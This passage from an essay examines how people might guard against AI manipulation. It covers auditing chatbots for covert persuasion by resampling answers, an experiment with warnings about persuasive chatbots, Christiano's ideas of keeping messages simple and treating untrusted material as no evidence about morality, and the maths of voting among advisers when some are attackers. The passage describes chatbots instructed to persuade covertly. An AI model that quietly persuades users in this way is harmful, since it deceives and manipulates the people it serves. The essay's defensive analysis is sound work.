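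The persuasion was subtle, which kept it hidden but also made it weak. This is reassuring when a chatbot must wait for a user to raise the right subject, but less so for people who seek out long conversations on ethics, because they raise it themselves. The instructions were also deliberately restrained, and the developer of a real system could train it to persuade.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could detect it by repeating the same prompts and looking for changes. By sampling many answers from an earlier version, auditors could measure the natural average, which Christiano's defender lacked. The method suits a public chatbot that answers auditors the same way it answers everyone else. It doesn't work against someone who writes to only one person, because there is nothing to compare the letters with.

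A warning can help too. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand told some participants that chatbots may be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). This cut the change in their political views by 48%. Warnings had failed to protect users of the opinionated writing assistants, perhaps because those users were composing the arguments themselves.

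It is less clear that the warning made anyone better at recognising manipulation. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect, although they would need to know this to correct for a slant. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether warned people would resist an honest adviser just as much, a question Orchinik and Rand leave to future work. If warned people would, the warning protects them from bad arguments but also makes them reject some good ones.

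### Shorter messages, trusted sources, or waiting

If nobody can reliably recognise manipulation, people can try to limit their exposure to it. Christiano had earlier proposed doing this by keeping inputs simple. He imagined many copies of himself working together on a problem. A clever argument that corrupts one copy would corrupt them all, so a majority vote would not help. The group should therefore split each question into parts too simple to contain such an argument.

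Christiano measured the complexity of a message by how many random messages one would expect to draw before getting it. Ten people could examine about two million random messages a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random messages would not contain a successful attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. If English carries roughly one bit per letter, as Claude Shannon estimated, the limit would lie between a short phrase and a long sentence.

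That is a severe restriction. Dai gave the example of translation, where skilled translators draw on knowledge they can use only when they see the whole sentence. A group that passes around single words can't use that knowledge and has to rely on dictionaries. Dai thought people's sense of what is helpful would be lost in the same way, leaving a system that takes every request too literally. Even more might be lost from a long philosophical argument. The restriction also doesn't stop an attacker who picks the better of two drafts, since by Christiano's measure this makes a message at most one bit more complex than an ordinary one.

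In 2021 Christiano suggested a different precaution, telling one's AI not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. The AI could still use such material for other purposes, but would rely on carefully chosen sources for moral questions. This would block Dai's attacker, but it would also prevent the AI from learning about morality from honest strangers.

Whether that is worth it depends on how common attackers are. Suppose a person answers a certain kind of yes-or-no moral question correctly 70% of the time. They can consult ten advisers. The honest ones are also right 70% of the time, independently of one another, while attackers always give the wrong answer. With one attacker, a majority vote of the ten (with a coin toss for ties) is right 82% of the time, so the person should listen. With two attackers, it is right only 68% of the time, and the person would do better alone.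 The person may not know whether there are one or two attackers. Choosing only trusted advisers would help, but an attacker who has already persuaded a trusted friend can still influence the person through that friend's sincere advice.

People could also wait until they are safer to answer hard moral questions. Christiano hoped that AI systems would compete for money and security on people's behalf while people took their time deciding what they wanted. He estimated that each year's delay in settling space would lose only about a billionth of the value at stake. But some questions can't be postponed. A hospital with one liver and two patients who need it has to choose between the patients now, and a law about what AI systems may do will affect who takes part in the later deliberation.

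Dai doubted that people would deliberate well once societies stopped competing. He suspected that good habits of reasoning had spread largely because societies that had them outcompeted others, and that without competition these habits might drift like fashions in clothing. He guessed that humanity would easily lose more than half of its future's potential value through poor deliberation, while Christiano guessed about a fifth, though neither had much evidence for his number. Christiano worried particularly that people would use AI to make their current views permanent.

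Postponement also requires people to stop trying to persuade one another in the meantime, or at least to stop listening. Christiano worried more about this than about whether communities could later regain trust in one another. People might go on arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them from what they read.
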